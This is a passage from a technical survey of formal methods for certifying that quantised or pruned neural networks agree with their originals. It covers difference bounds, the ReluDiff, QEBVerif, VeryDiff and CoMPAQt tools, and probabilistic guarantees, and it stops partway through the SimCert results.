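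Hu and colleagues build the network from operations with Lipschitz constant 1. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector, and the product of their norms is 1 at any depth. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some activations by one position. They prove that a convolution applied to one channel at a time, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A shift is therefore essentially the only convolution of this type that the network could use.

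An image's certificate covers every pixel change with Euclidean norm at most $\varepsilon$. On ImageNet photographs with $\varepsilon = 1$, the share of images both correctly classified and certified was up to 8% higher for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters than for earlier Lipschitz networks. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters.

This guarantee covers one network's robustness to changes in its input. It does not compare a compressed network with its original, but the design would suit such a comparison. If rounding adds an error matrix of norm 0.01 to an orthogonal layer, the layer's norm rises to at most 1.01. If the activations entering every layer have norm 1 and are not rounded, the layer-by-layer bound on their shift is about 0.64 after fifty layers, which is less than their norm.

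### Bounds for a compressed transformer

The same approach gives a bound for an ordinary attention head after weight compression. Suppose compression changes $A$ to $A' = A + E_A$ and $V$ to $V' = V + E_V$, and that normalisation keeps every incoming token's norm at most $R$ in both networks. If no incoming token shifts by more than $r$, then no output shifts by more than

$$\|V'\|\,(1 + 2\|A'\|R^2)\,r + \|E_V\|\,R + \|V\|\,\|E_A\|\,R^3.$$

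The first term comes from the earlier shift and the second from the change in $V$. The third comes from the change in the scores, which is at most $\|E_A\|R^2$ and moves each weighted average by at most $R$ times as much. A developer can calculate every quantity in the bound from the two sets of weights. With several heads, the bounds for each head are multiplied by the norms of the matrices that combine the heads, then added. The residual connection adds a further $r$. Rounding the activations or the key-value cache requires extra terms.

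Because $R$ comes from the normalisation weights, the bound holds for every text of any length, but it is large. In BERT and GPT-2, $\|A\|R^2$ is at least as large as the $R^2\gamma$ that Castin and colleagues measured, so 100 is a favourable value for $\|A\|R^2$. With that value and $\|V\| = 1$, the head can multiply an incoming shift by about 200. If compression changes $A$ and $V$ by 1% of their norms, the new error can reach $1.01R$, while the head's original output has norm at most $R$. Reducing the new error to about 1% of $R$ requires weight errors a hundred times smaller, or about seven more bits per weight.

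Over twelve such layers, the factors of 200 multiply to more than $10^{27}$, even without the normalisation and feed-forward layers. A valid bound therefore exists for a whole compressed transformer, but it is vacuous for an ordinary trained model. A developer can still certify a linear classifier or probe that reads activations shortly after the last compressed layer. They can also certify the final normalisation and output layer if a separate bound limits the shift in the input to those layers. A bound can remain useful across more layers if the transformer was trained with tight norm limits and the developer recalculates the norms from the compressed weights.

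All these bounds assume exact arithmetic. Murray's method for including floating-point errors covers activation functions that act on one number at a time and are computed without rounding, such as ReLU. Softmax and layer normalisation meet neither condition. The theory does not yet include residual connections or activation functions whose computation involves rounding, though Murray expects each to need only one extra term.

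## Bounding the difference between the original and the compressed network

The layer-by-layer bounds reduce each layer to a few norms, which makes them quick to compute but very loose in deep networks. *Differential verification* keeps more detail, using the weights of both networks to bound how much each neuron's value can differ between the original and the compressed network over a given region of inputs.

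### Why separate analysis fails

As the earlier example of $2.1x$ and $2x$ showed, subtracting two networks' output ranges ignores the input they share. If two identical networks have outputs between 0 and 1 over some region, subtraction gives [−1, 1], so the networks seem to differ by up to 1. Tracking the difference layer by layer gives 0, because identical weights add nothing to it.

Paulsen and colleagues tried this test on ReluVal and DeepPoly, two verifiers built for single networks. They joined the two copies into one network that computes $f'(x) - f(x)$, so that both copies received the same input. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly cannot prove the claim in any amount of time. Both tools approximate any ReLU that may be on for some inputs and off for others, which loses most of the relationship between the two copies. ReluDiff, their own tool, finished the proof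 in under a second.

### The difference across a linear layer

Let $a_i$ be an activation entering a layer of the reference network, $a_i'$ its counterpart in the compressed network, and $d_i = a_i' - a_i$. The inputs to neuron $j$'s ReLU are $z_j$ and $z_j'$. With compressed weights $W' = W + E$ and unchanged offsets,

$$z_j' - z_j = \sum_i \big(W_{ji}'\,d_i + E_{ji}\,a_i\big).$$

This is the same split as in the Lipschitz derivation, but each quantity is now an interval with a sign. The verifier already has an interval for every $d_i$ from the previous layer, and it computes the range of every $a_i$ by analysing the reference network.

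In an example from Paulsen and colleagues, $x_1$ lies between 4 and 6 and $x_2$ between 1 and 5. Rounding changes a neuron's weights from (1.9, −2.1) to (2, −2). Both networks receive the same inputs, so every $d_i$ is zero and the difference is $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$, which lies in [0.5, 1.1].

### The difference across a ReLU

A ReLU is *active* if its input is positive throughout the region, *inactive* if its input is never positive, and *uncertain* otherwise. With two networks there are nine combinations. Writing $z$ and $z' = z + d$ for the two inputs, the outputs differ as follows:

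| Reference ReLU | Compressed ReLU | Difference in output |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 |
| Active | Active | $d$ |
| Inactive | Active | $z'$ |
| Active | Inactive | $-z$ |
| Inactive | Uncertain | $\max(0, z')$ |
| Uncertain | Inactive | $-\max(0, z)$ |
| Active | Uncertain | $\max(-z, d)$ |
| Uncertain | Active | $\min(z', d)$ |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | between 0 and $d$ |

The last row holds because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. In the example, the neuron's input runs from −2.9 to 9.3 in the reference network and from −2 to 10 in the compressed one, so both ReLUs are uncertain. The last row bounds the difference between their outputs to [0, 1.1], whereas subtracting their output ranges gives [−9.3, 10].

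ReluDiff's bounds are also tighter at the output. For the whole example network, which has two hidden layers of two neurons each, ReluDiff bounds the difference between the original and compressed outputs to [−0.53, 6.81]. Analysing the two networks separately gives [−25.76, 22.93], and joining them and applying ReluVal's method gives [−21.36, 19.13].

Intervals can still lose relationships between neurons. Suppose compression shifts two activations by $0.1x$ each, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true difference is 0, but subtracting the two intervals, each [−0.1, 0.1], gives [−0.2, 0.2]. ReluDiff keeps its bounds as formulas in the inputs where it can, so that such terms cancel. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, ReluDiff often has to replace the formula with plain numbers.

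If the final interval is too wide, ReluDiff divides the region in two along one input and analyses each half, where fewer ReLUs are uncertain. It splits the input with the largest product of range width and a bound on how much the two networks' slopes differ in that input. In one of the paper's examples, the slopes differ by 0.1 in $x_1$ and by up to 1 in $x_2$, so ReluDiff splits $x_2$. A single-network verifier would split $x_1$, because the reference output has slope 1.1 in $x_1$ and a slope of magnitude at most 0.5 in $x_2$.

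### What ReluDiff proved

Paulsen and colleagues tested 49 networks after truncating their weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers, a mild form of compression. Forty-five of them belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The others recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or classify human activities from a phone's motion sensors. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem:

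| Benchmark | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, three pixels vary freely | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| MNIST, every pixel varies by up to 3 grey levels | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| Human activity | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

The advantage is greatest when every input varies. On one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff needed about 66,000 subregions and 47 seconds to cover 42 networks. ReluVal examined more than 66 million subregions and took over six hours without verifying all of them.

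All 78 of ReluDiff's MNIST failures occurred on the largest network, which has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Splitting the input range works well with five inputs, but halving the range of one of 784 pixels usually removes little uncertainty. Paulsen and colleagues designed the method for control systems with few inputs and do not settle how well splitting works elsewhere.

Each of these proofs limits the change in a single class's score, which is not enough to certify a decision. The MNIST tolerance was 1, for scores that typically lie between −10 and 10. If the same limit held for all ten scores, the compressed network would make the same decision at every input where the reference margin exceeds 2. Replacing the last layer's weights with the pairwise differences $w_a - w_b$ is tighter, because the recursion then directly bounds the change in each class's lead over another.

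The recursion also applies to a frozen linear probe, treated as one more layer with $E = 0$ after the layer it reads. The intervals for that layer's neurons bound the shift in its activations, and the recursion uses them to compute an interval for the change in the probe's score.

### A semidefinite program for two networks

The semidefinite program described earlier finds a Lipschitz constant by comparing one network with itself at two inputs. Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, use the same kind of program to compare two different networks. The compressed network may also round its input, so it receives $x'$ while the reference network receives $x$. The program looks for small non-negative numbers $\gamma$ such that, for all inputs in a region,

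$$\|f'(x') - f(x)\|_2^2 \le \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\|x\|_2^2 + \gamma_2\|x'\|_2^2 + \gamma_3\|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

The program replaces each nonlinear function with *quadratic constraints*, which are inequalities that the function's inputs and outputs always satisfy. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $a$ satisfies $a \ge 0$, $a - z \ge 0$ and $a(a-z) = 0$. Multiplying a non-negative term from one network by one from the other gives constraints that link the two networks, such as $a(a'-z') \ge 0$, where primes mark the second network. Together, these constraints imply the slope inequality $d\,(z'-z-d) \ge 0$ for the difference $d = a' - a$.

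Rounding fits the same framework, although it has no Lipschitz constant. If rounding moves a number by at most one step $s$, then

$$\big(s + q(x) - x\big)\big(s - q(x) + x\big) \ge 0.$$

The program then combines the constraints to prove the bound. Take a reference network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.1x)$ and a compressed one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. Let $d$ be the reference output minus the compressed one. The slope inequality is $d(0.1x-d) \ge 0$, and the input region gives $1 - x^2 \ge 0$. Multiplying these by 2 and 0.01 and adding them to $d^2 - \gamma_0$ gives

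$$(d^2 - \gamma_0) + 2d(0.1x - d) + 0.01(1-x^2) = -(d-0.1x)^2 + 0.01 - \gamma_0 .$$

With $\gamma_0 = 0.01$, the right side is never positive. The two added terms are never negative, so $d^2$ is at most 0.01 and the outputs differ by at most 0.1, which is the exact maximum. Subtracting the separate output ranges would give a bound of 2.1. For a larger network, the solver finds the multipliers by optimisation, and the bound is usually not exact.

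Li and colleagues leave saturation, which occurs when a value is too large for the number format, out of their quantisation model, arguing that hardware can use wide enough temporary registers. They also leave out the rounding of activations. They suggest that the program could include this rounding if the rounded activation function satisfies the constraints, but a rounded ReLU violates the slope inequality at every jump. (Their table of properties lists rounding as having a limited slope, but the constraints they use for rounded inputs don't depend on this.) The bound therefore covers a network with rounded weights, offsets and inputs that computes everything else exactly.

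They tested the bound on random networks with one input, one output and ten neurons per hidden layer, using a rounding step of 0.25. Their tightness score is the logarithm of the ratio between the squared bound and the squared difference. Converted into ordinary ratios, averaged over 100 networks, the results are:

| Hidden layers | Bound relative to actual difference, typical input | Same ratio at the tightest input | Running time |
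|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 s |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 s |
| 3 | 10 | 3.8 | 20 s |
| 4 | 20 | 7.0 | 88 s |

The ratio for a typical input makes the bound look looser than it is, because a worst-case bound must be too large for inputs on which the two networks closely agree. But even on the input where it is tightest, the bound for four layers is seven times too large.

Running time limits the method more severely. Li and colleagues cite a running time that grows as $n^6$ for $n$ neurons, and memory use that grows as $n^4$. At that rate, the 88 seconds measured for 40 neurons would become about six months for 300 neurons, the size of one ACAS Xu network. However, the program handles any activation function with suitable constraints, and it can compare networks with different numbers of neurons, so it covers structured pruning without padding the smaller network.

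### Networks that also round their activations

Many deployed networks round activations as well as weights, so a bound for rounded weights alone can be too small. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives an example network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Over a small input region, rounding only the weights changes the output by at most 0.044. Rounding the activations too raises the maximum to 0.067.

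QEBVerif, their tool, models a compressed network that works in integers. Each hidden layer multiplies by integer weights, rounds the results to a grid and clamps them between zero and the largest value the grid can hold. The tool tries to prove that the predicted class's score changes by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$ throughout a region of integer inputs:

1. It computes a range for every neuron in each network.
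2. For each linear layer, it applies the difference recursion and adds half a rounding step on either side.
3. It carries each difference through the activation functions. The reference ReLU still has three possible states. The compressed neuron has six, because its range may lie below, inside or above the clamping limits, or cross either or both of them. This gives 18 combinations.
4. If the output difference stays within $\epsilon$, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool passes the problem to an exact solver.

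In the same example, over a somewhat larger region, the difference at the first hidden neuron lies in [−0.194, 0.133]. The half-step allowance for rounding, 0.125 on each side, accounts for three-quarters of that width. At the output, the tool bounds the difference within [−0.245, 0.118]. Running both networks on all 49 integer inputs in the region gives differences between −0.152 and 0.002, so the bound is about 1.6 times the largest actual error. Subtracting the networks' output ranges would give a wider interval, [−0.354, 0.330].

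Adding a fixed allowance at each neuron makes the intervals looser with each layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a symbolic version that bounds each neuron above and below by linear formulas in the network's inputs. It subtracts one network's formulas from the other's before substituting any numbers, so the terms they share cancel.

The exact solver works on a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The constraints describe both networks, including rounding and clamping, and require their scores to differ by at least $\epsilon$. A solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the tolerance is proven. To narrow the search, the tool gives the solver the difference intervals it already computed for the hidden neurons. With enough time this step always reaches an answer, but the experiments limited each task to an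 hour.

For each MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues set 150 tasks, made from 30 images and tolerances of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Every pixel could vary by up to 3 grey levels. The table shows how many tasks each analysis proved without the exact solver:

| Hidden layers | Separate ranges, 8 bits | Interval differences, 8 bits | Symbolic differences, 8 bits | Symbolic differences, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
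| 1 × 100 neurons | 64 | 135 | 136 | 88 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 | 49 |
| 3 × 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 1 |
| 2 × 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 | 35 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 1 |

These counts are lower limits on how often the tolerance holds, and some of the unproven claims may be false. Depth reduces the number of proofs more than width does, since the network with two layers of 512 neurons yields more proofs than the one with three layers of 100. For the largest network at 8 bits, the symbolic analysis took about four and a half minutes per task and reduced the average width of the output difference from 226 to 6.2.

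Symbolic analysis proves more tasks than separate analysis at some bit widths and fewer at others. On the smallest ACAS Xu regions, symbolic analysis proved 24 of 25 tasks at 8 bits and all 25 at 10 bits, while separate analysis proved none at either width. At 4 bits, separate analysis proved 15 and symbolic analysis proved none. Zhang and colleagues report that the exact solver resolves many of the tasks that difference analysis leaves undecided.

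### Verifying the integer arithmetic exactly

A verifier can also describe a quantised network's computation as a logical formula at the level of individual bits. A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for an input that breaks the required property. The formula reproduces the rounding and clamping exactly, so the verifier needs no half-step allowance.

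*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that verifying quantized neural networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable using memory polynomial in the size of the input. By contrast, verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with exact real arithmetic and linear requirements on inputs and outputs. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that PSPACE contains harder problems.

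The proof starts from logical formulas that must hold for all values of some variables. A formula with $k$ such variables has $2^k$ cases, and the construction stores one truth value per case in a single number $2^k$ bits wide. The problem description stays short because the width is written in binary, so a width of a billion bits takes only 30 binary digits.

Practical networks don't use numbers that wide. With 8-bit numbers, a counterexample is a short list of small integers, and running the network confirms it quickly, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. The theorem also allows specifications that combine numbers bit by bit, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge is more than ordinary specifications need. The result therefore doesn't prove that verifying an 8-bit classifier is harder than verifying its real-valued original. In practice it usually is harder, because rounding turns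 each activation function into a step function with many steps, which solvers based on linear programming handle very inefficiently.

Henzinger and colleagues made the formulas smaller by removing branches that an activation function can never take, storing each number in as few bits as possible and reusing repeated multiplications. They tested whether a 6-bit MNIST classifier with 52,650 parameters kept the correct class when every pixel could change by up to a given radius. These are the shares of problems solved:

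| Radius | Earlier encoding, same underlying solver | Simplified encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Removing unused branches accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the overall share of solved problems falls from 81% to 23%. These tests check the robustness of one network, so they show how much computation exact arithmetic takes but don't compare that network with the original. A comparison would have to encode the original network as well.

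### Checking equivalence during compression

All these methods verify a compressed network that already exists. If the proof fails, the developer has to choose another network and start again. *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, by Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues, extends CEG4N, which automates this loop. CEG4N first searches for a small bit width for each layer such that the quantised network agrees with the original on a finite list of inputs. A verifier then checks whether the two networks agree over whole regions of inputs. If it finds an input where they disagree, CEG4N adds it to the list and searches again.

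Each counterexample rules out the candidate that failed on it. There are finitely many combinations of bit widths, so the loop must end if the verifier always returns an answer. Most candidates also fail quickly, because running a network on a short list of inputs takes far less time than a proof.

A developer can require top-1 equivalence, which preserves the chosen class, or *ε-equivalence*, which limits the change in the output to $\epsilon$. Only top-1 equivalence is preserved in full over successive compressions. If a 16-bit network chooses the same class as the original on a set of inputs, and an 8-bit network chooses the same class as the 16-bit one on those inputs, then the 8-bit network also chooses the same class as the original. With ε-equivalence the tolerances add, so if two compressions each change the output by at most 0.1, the total change is only guaranteed to be at most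 0.2.

CEG4N can use different verifiers. One translates both networks into a program and passes it to an SMT solver. Another, NNEQUIV, divides the input region into pieces on which both networks are linear and compares the networks on each piece. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of uncertain ReLUs.

The framework rounds only the weights and assumes that the network converts them back to floating point for computation. It doesn't retrain the compressed network, because Matos and colleagues warn that quantisation-aware training may break the assumptions of existing equivalence verifiers. They report that the framework successfully quantised every network in their evaluation, with accuracy up to 163% better than with leading quantisation methods. Because that figure is the largest relative improvement, it mainly shows that a competing method did very badly on at least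 one network.

### Choosing between the methods

The main differences lie in the arithmetic each method models and in what makes it slow:

| Method | Compression it models | What it can prove | Networks tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff | Changed weights | Limit on the change in a score | Up to 4,096 hidden neurons | Splitting regions with many inputs |
| Semidefinite program | Changed weights, rounded inputs | Limit on the change in the output | Up to 40 hidden neurons | Time grows as $n^6$ |
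| QEBVerif | Rounded and clamped weights and activations | Limit on the change in a score | Up to 4,096 hidden neurons | Exact solver, when difference analysis fails |
| Bit-exact encoding | Integer arithmetic, bit by bit | The decision itself, for one network | 96 hidden neurons | Searching a large logical formula |
| CEG4N | Rounded weights | The same class, or a limit on the change in the output | ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, among others | A new proof for each candidate |

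ReluDiff is the natural first choice for a small network when compression changes only the weights. If the device also rounds activations, ReluDiff's result doesn't apply, and the developer needs QEBVerif or an exact encoding. The semidefinite program is useful mainly for very small networks, or when pruning has removed neurons and left no one-to-one match between the neurons of the two networks.

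The largest of these networks is far smaller than a language model, and the experiments with ReluDiff, the semidefinite program and QEBVerif all used feed-forward ReLU networks. The linear-layer recursion would work inside a transformer, but attention and normalisation would need their own difference rules. Each proof covers only its stated region, usually a small neighbourhood of one input. For the score-based methods, the reference margin must be large enough throughout that region.

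## Guarantees over all inputs and over most inputs

Most of the equivalence proofs so far cover only a small neighbourhood of one input. A developer would prefer a guarantee for every possible input, but the compressed network almost always chooses a different class from the original on some inputs. Researchers therefore prove weaker claims that either exclude inputs on which a network is unsure or allow the networks to disagree on a small share of inputs.

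### Why the networks almost always disagree somewhere

Two classes tie for the highest score on a decision boundary of the reference network, and the top class's lead over the runner-up is arbitrarily small near the boundary. If compression moves the boundary at all, the reference and compressed networks disagree on the inputs between its old and new positions. A smaller compression error narrows this region but does not remove it.

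*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives a small example, a network with two inputs. When one input is zero and the other is $x$, the network's scores are $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x - 0.63)$ and 0.01, so its decision changes at $x = 0.711$. The 4-bit version rounds the input, the weights and the activations, and its decision changes at $x = 0.7$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the two networks disagree only between these points.

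A region that contains no boundary avoids the problem, so proofs around single inputs can succeed. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) argues that proving full agreement over large regions is typically impossible because pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere. It also proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks agree fully over a region is coNP-complete, about as hard as verifying a single network.

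### Agreement on confident inputs

Teuber and colleagues propose *δ-Top-1 equivalence*. Within a region of inputs, the compressed network must choose the same class as the reference network whenever the reference network gives that class a softmax probability of at least $\delta$, where $\delta$ is at least 1/2.

This condition is a margin condition in another form. If class $a$ has probability at least $\delta$ and the logits are $z_j$, then

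$$(1-\delta)\,e^{z_a} \ge \delta\sum_{j\ne a}e^{z_j} \ge \delta\,e^{z_b}$$

for every competitor $b$, so

$$z_a - z_b \ge \ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The guaranteed lead is 0 at 50% confidence, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. By the single-logit rule, every decision made with at least 90% confidence survives if no logit changes by more than 1.09.

The implication holds in only one direction when there are more than two classes. If class $a$ leads each of four competitors by exactly 2.20, its probability is 9/13, or 69%. A verifier that uses the lead instead of the probability therefore checks some inputs that the property does not cover. Its proofs remain sound, but it can find a disagreement that is not a counterexample to the property.

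### Differential zonotopes

To prove the property, Teuber and colleagues combine differential verification with *zonotopes*, which describe each neuron's value by a formula of the form

$$c + g_1\varepsilon_1 + \dots + g_n\varepsilon_n, \qquad -1 \le \varepsilon_i \le 1.$$

The variables $\varepsilon_i$ initially stand for the inputs. All neurons' formulas use the same variables, so common terms cancel when the verifier subtracts one formula from another.

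Linear layers preserve this form exactly, but a ReLU that may be on or off needs an approximation. If its input is $\varepsilon_1$, the output becomes $0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.25 + 0.25\varepsilon_2$, where the new variable $\varepsilon_2$ covers the approximation error. Analysing two identical networks separately gives each its own error variable, so this neuron's outputs in the two networks seem to differ by up to 0.5.

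A *differential zonotope* avoids this by describing the difference between the networks directly. The verifier carries three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network and one for their difference, which starts at zero. At a linear layer it applies the difference recursion used by ReluDiff. At a ReLU, it adds a new error variable to the difference in only three of the nine combinations of states. If both ReLUs are uncertain and the difference $d$ between their inputs lies in [−0.1, 0.1], the new difference is $0.5d + 0.05\varepsilon$, which stays in the same interval.

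Their tool, VeryDiff, then considers each pair of classes $a$ and $b$. It uses linear programming to find the largest lead that $b$ could have over $a$ in the compressed network when $a$ leads by the required amount in the original. If no such lead is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise VeryDiff checks whether the networks really disagree at the input it found. If they do not, it halves the region and analyses each half.

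Tracking the difference helps only because the property requires a larger lead in the reference network than in the compressed one. Suppose compression can lower a lead by at most 0.3. At 90% confidence, the reference network's lead is at least 2.20, so the compressed network's lead is at least 1.90. For full agreement, the reference network's lead may be zero, so the same bound allows a compressed lead of −0.3, which would change the decision. On one family of pruned MNIST networks, tracking the difference raised the number of proofs that the outputs differ by less than 1 from 23 to 352. It lowered the number of proofs of full agreement from 895 to 885, because the extra computation left less time for splitting regions.

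### What VeryDiff proved

Teuber and colleagues trained networks to classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where classifiers must run within strict time limits. The networks had 16 inputs, five classes and 40 to 160 hidden neurons. The researchers pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons, retrained the networks briefly, and tested input boxes of 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, with confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999.

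With ten minutes for each of 1,600 problems, VeryDiff proved 77, refuted 1,427 with counterexamples and left 96 undecided. A leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 18. In one case VeryDiff proved agreement at 90% confidence in 300 seconds. Without the differential zonotope, it had covered 19% of the region when time ran out.

Some of the counterexamples are unsurprising because the four-layer classifier's accuracy fell from 75% to between 33% and 36% after pruning removed 30% or more of its neurons, even with retraining. Results were better on networks that use seven measurements to distinguish two varieties of rice. VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 problems for networks that were only pruned, and 347 of 1,152 for networks that were also retrained.

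We can't tell from the threshold alone how many inputs such a proof covers. Doubling all the logits of a two-class network leaves its decisions unchanged but raises a confidence of 90% to 98.8%. At a threshold of 0.9999999, the required lead is 16.1. There may be few inputs that reach it, and if none do, the property holds trivially. These results also cover only pruned networks. Teuber and colleagues left out quantised ones because current equivalence verifiers don't handle floating-point errors in a principled way.

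### Falling back to higher precision

A deployed system cannot check the reference network's confidence without running it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore measure the margin on the quantised network. For each class $c$, their algorithm, CoMPAQt, looks for the largest margin with which the quantised network can choose $c$ when the reference network does not:

$$d_c = \max_x\, m'_c(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{class}'(x) = c,\;\; \mathrm{class}(x) \ne c.$$

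Here $m'_c$ is the quantised network's margin, $\mathrm{class}'$ and $\mathrm{class}$ are the two decisions, and $x$ ranges over all inputs with entries between 0 and 1. If the quantised network chooses $c$ with a margin above $d_c$, the reference network also chooses $c$.

In the 4-bit example, the quantised scores are 0.067 and 0.01 where the networks disagree, so $d_c$ along that line is 0.057. At $x = 0.8$ the margin is 0.123, which exceeds $d_c$, so the decision is safe. Between 0.711 and 0.767 the networks agree, but the test cannot confirm this because the quantised margin is still 0.057.

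CoMPAQt computes the bound with a mixed-integer linear program that describes both networks. Describing one 8-bit ReLU exactly takes ten yes-or-no variables, eight for the rounding steps and two for clipping, whereas an ordinary ReLU takes one. Instead of modeling the steps, CoMPAQt lets the rounded value be anything within half a step of the unrounded value, and it drops the variable for upper clipping where it can. It also limits how far each neuron can differ from its counterpart in the other network. These changes can make the bound larger than necessary but never too small. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid upper bound.

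When a margin is too small, the system runs the input again at a higher precision, which it chooses by comparing the current margin with the stored bounds. If no quantised network passes its test, the system runs the reference network. The final decision therefore always matches the reference network's, unless floating-point errors that the program does not model change it.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks that predict income from census records (Adult), predict credit-card defaults (Credit) and recognise digits (MNIST). The table gives the share of test inputs on which the bound guarantees agreement, and the share on which the 8-bit network actually agrees. The networks were quantised after training, with ranges wide enough to avoid clipping.

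| Network | Guaranteed, 8 bits | Actual agreement, 8 bits | Guaranteed, 12 bits | Guaranteed, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 × 50 neurons | 64.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Credit, 2 × 50 | 80.8% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 14.0% | 98.7% | 91.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 15.0% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 99.6% |

At 8 bits, the small MNIST classifier disagrees with its original on 1.3% of test images, but the system has to rerun 86% of the test images because one bound per class has to cover every arrangement of pixels, including many that look nothing like a digit. Training with simulated quantisation raised the guaranteed 8-bit share from 60% to 81% for a convolutional Adult network and from 75% to 96% for a Credit one.

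How much computation the fallback saves depends on the bit width it starts at. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure the computation in a multiplication as the square of its bit width, counting ordinary floating point as 24 bits. Starting at 8 bits reduces average computation by a factor of 6.2 for the Credit network in the table but only 2.7 for the small MNIST network. Starting at 12 bits saves more for MNIST, a factor of 3.2, because most 8-bit runs are wasted. The system must also store several versions of the network.

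Even for these tiny networks, computing an 8-bit bound took 1.1 hours on average, with the solver using 32 cores and a 1.5-hour time limit. Once the bounds are computed, checking an input at run time takes only a comparison. The guarantee also holds for unfamiliar inputs. On MNIST images corrupted with snow, noise or blur, the fallback added about as much overhead as it did on clean images.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen trained five small networks for collision avoidance and simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters of 300 seconds each, with one decision per second. In the encounter they describe in detail, the system used 8 bits for 41% of the steps, 12 bits for 51% and 16 bits for 8%, and never ran the reference network. In all the encounters, the aircraft followed exactly the same path as with the reference network. With the 8-bit networks alone, the paths differed by 72,104 feet on average,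 because one changed decision alters the inputs to all later ones, though a different path is not necessarily less safe.

A second version avoids high precision by using several low-precision networks trained from different random starting points. The system runs them one at a time and returns the first decision that passes its test. Passing the test shows only that the network agrees with its own full-precision version, which is a different network from the original reference. This version therefore does not guarantee agreement with the reference network, although the two agreed on at least 99.97% of test inputs in the experiments.

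### Agreement over most of a region

SimCert, from Li and colleagues, includes inputs that the network classifies with low confidence, but allows the guarantee to fail on a small share of the input region. It certifies that the outputs of the original and compressed networks differ by at most $\epsilon$ on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the region's volume, so a point drawn uniformly from the region meets this bound with probability at least $\gamma$.

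A differential analysis first encloses the output difference between two linear functions of the input:

$$\delta^L(x) \le f(x) - f'(x) \le \delta^U(x).$$

The difference can exceed the tolerance only if $\delta^U(x) > \epsilon$ or $\delta^L(x) < -\epsilon$. SimCert bounds the probability of each event and subtracts both bounds from 1.

An earlier method for single networks, PROVEN, bounds such probabilities with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of a random quantity. If $Z$ varies over an interval of width $K$, the probability that it exceeds its mean by at least $t$ is at most $\exp(-2t^2/K^2)$. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance $\sigma^2$ and the largest deviation from the mean, $M$, limits the same probability to

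$$\exp\left(-\frac{3t^2}{6\sigma^2 + 2Mt}\right).$$

It gives a smaller bound when $\sigma^2 < K^2/4 - Mt/3$. Li and colleagues expect this to be common after compression, because the difference between similar networks' outputs varies little.

In their example, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the lower function is $0.09x - 0.45$, the upper one is $0.03x + 0.40$, and the tolerance is 0.5:

| Method | Chance of exceeding 0.5 | Chance of falling below −0.5 | Guaranteed probability |
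|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | at most 0.004 | at most 0.857 | 0.139 |
| Bernstein | at most 0.021 | at most 0.743 | 0.236 |
| Exact calculation | 0 | 0.222 | 0.778 |

Bernstein's inequality improves the total by about 70%, but it gives a worse bound for the upper function. Using the better inequality for each event would give a total of 0.254. The exact values are easy to calculate here, though this is harder with hundreds of inputs. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when $x$ is less than −0.556, so most of the remaining gap comes from the probability inequality rather than the analysis of the networks.

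Li and colleagues tested digit classifiers with three and four layers of 1,024 neurons, letting 15 pixels vary and requiring the guarantee to hold with 99.99% probability. Using Bernstein's inequality increased the certified radius, the largest change allowed in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.021 to 0.032 for the three-layer network and from 0.012 to 0.017 for the four-layer network.

They also pruned a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons and varied 30 pixels. The worst-case column allows no exceptions:

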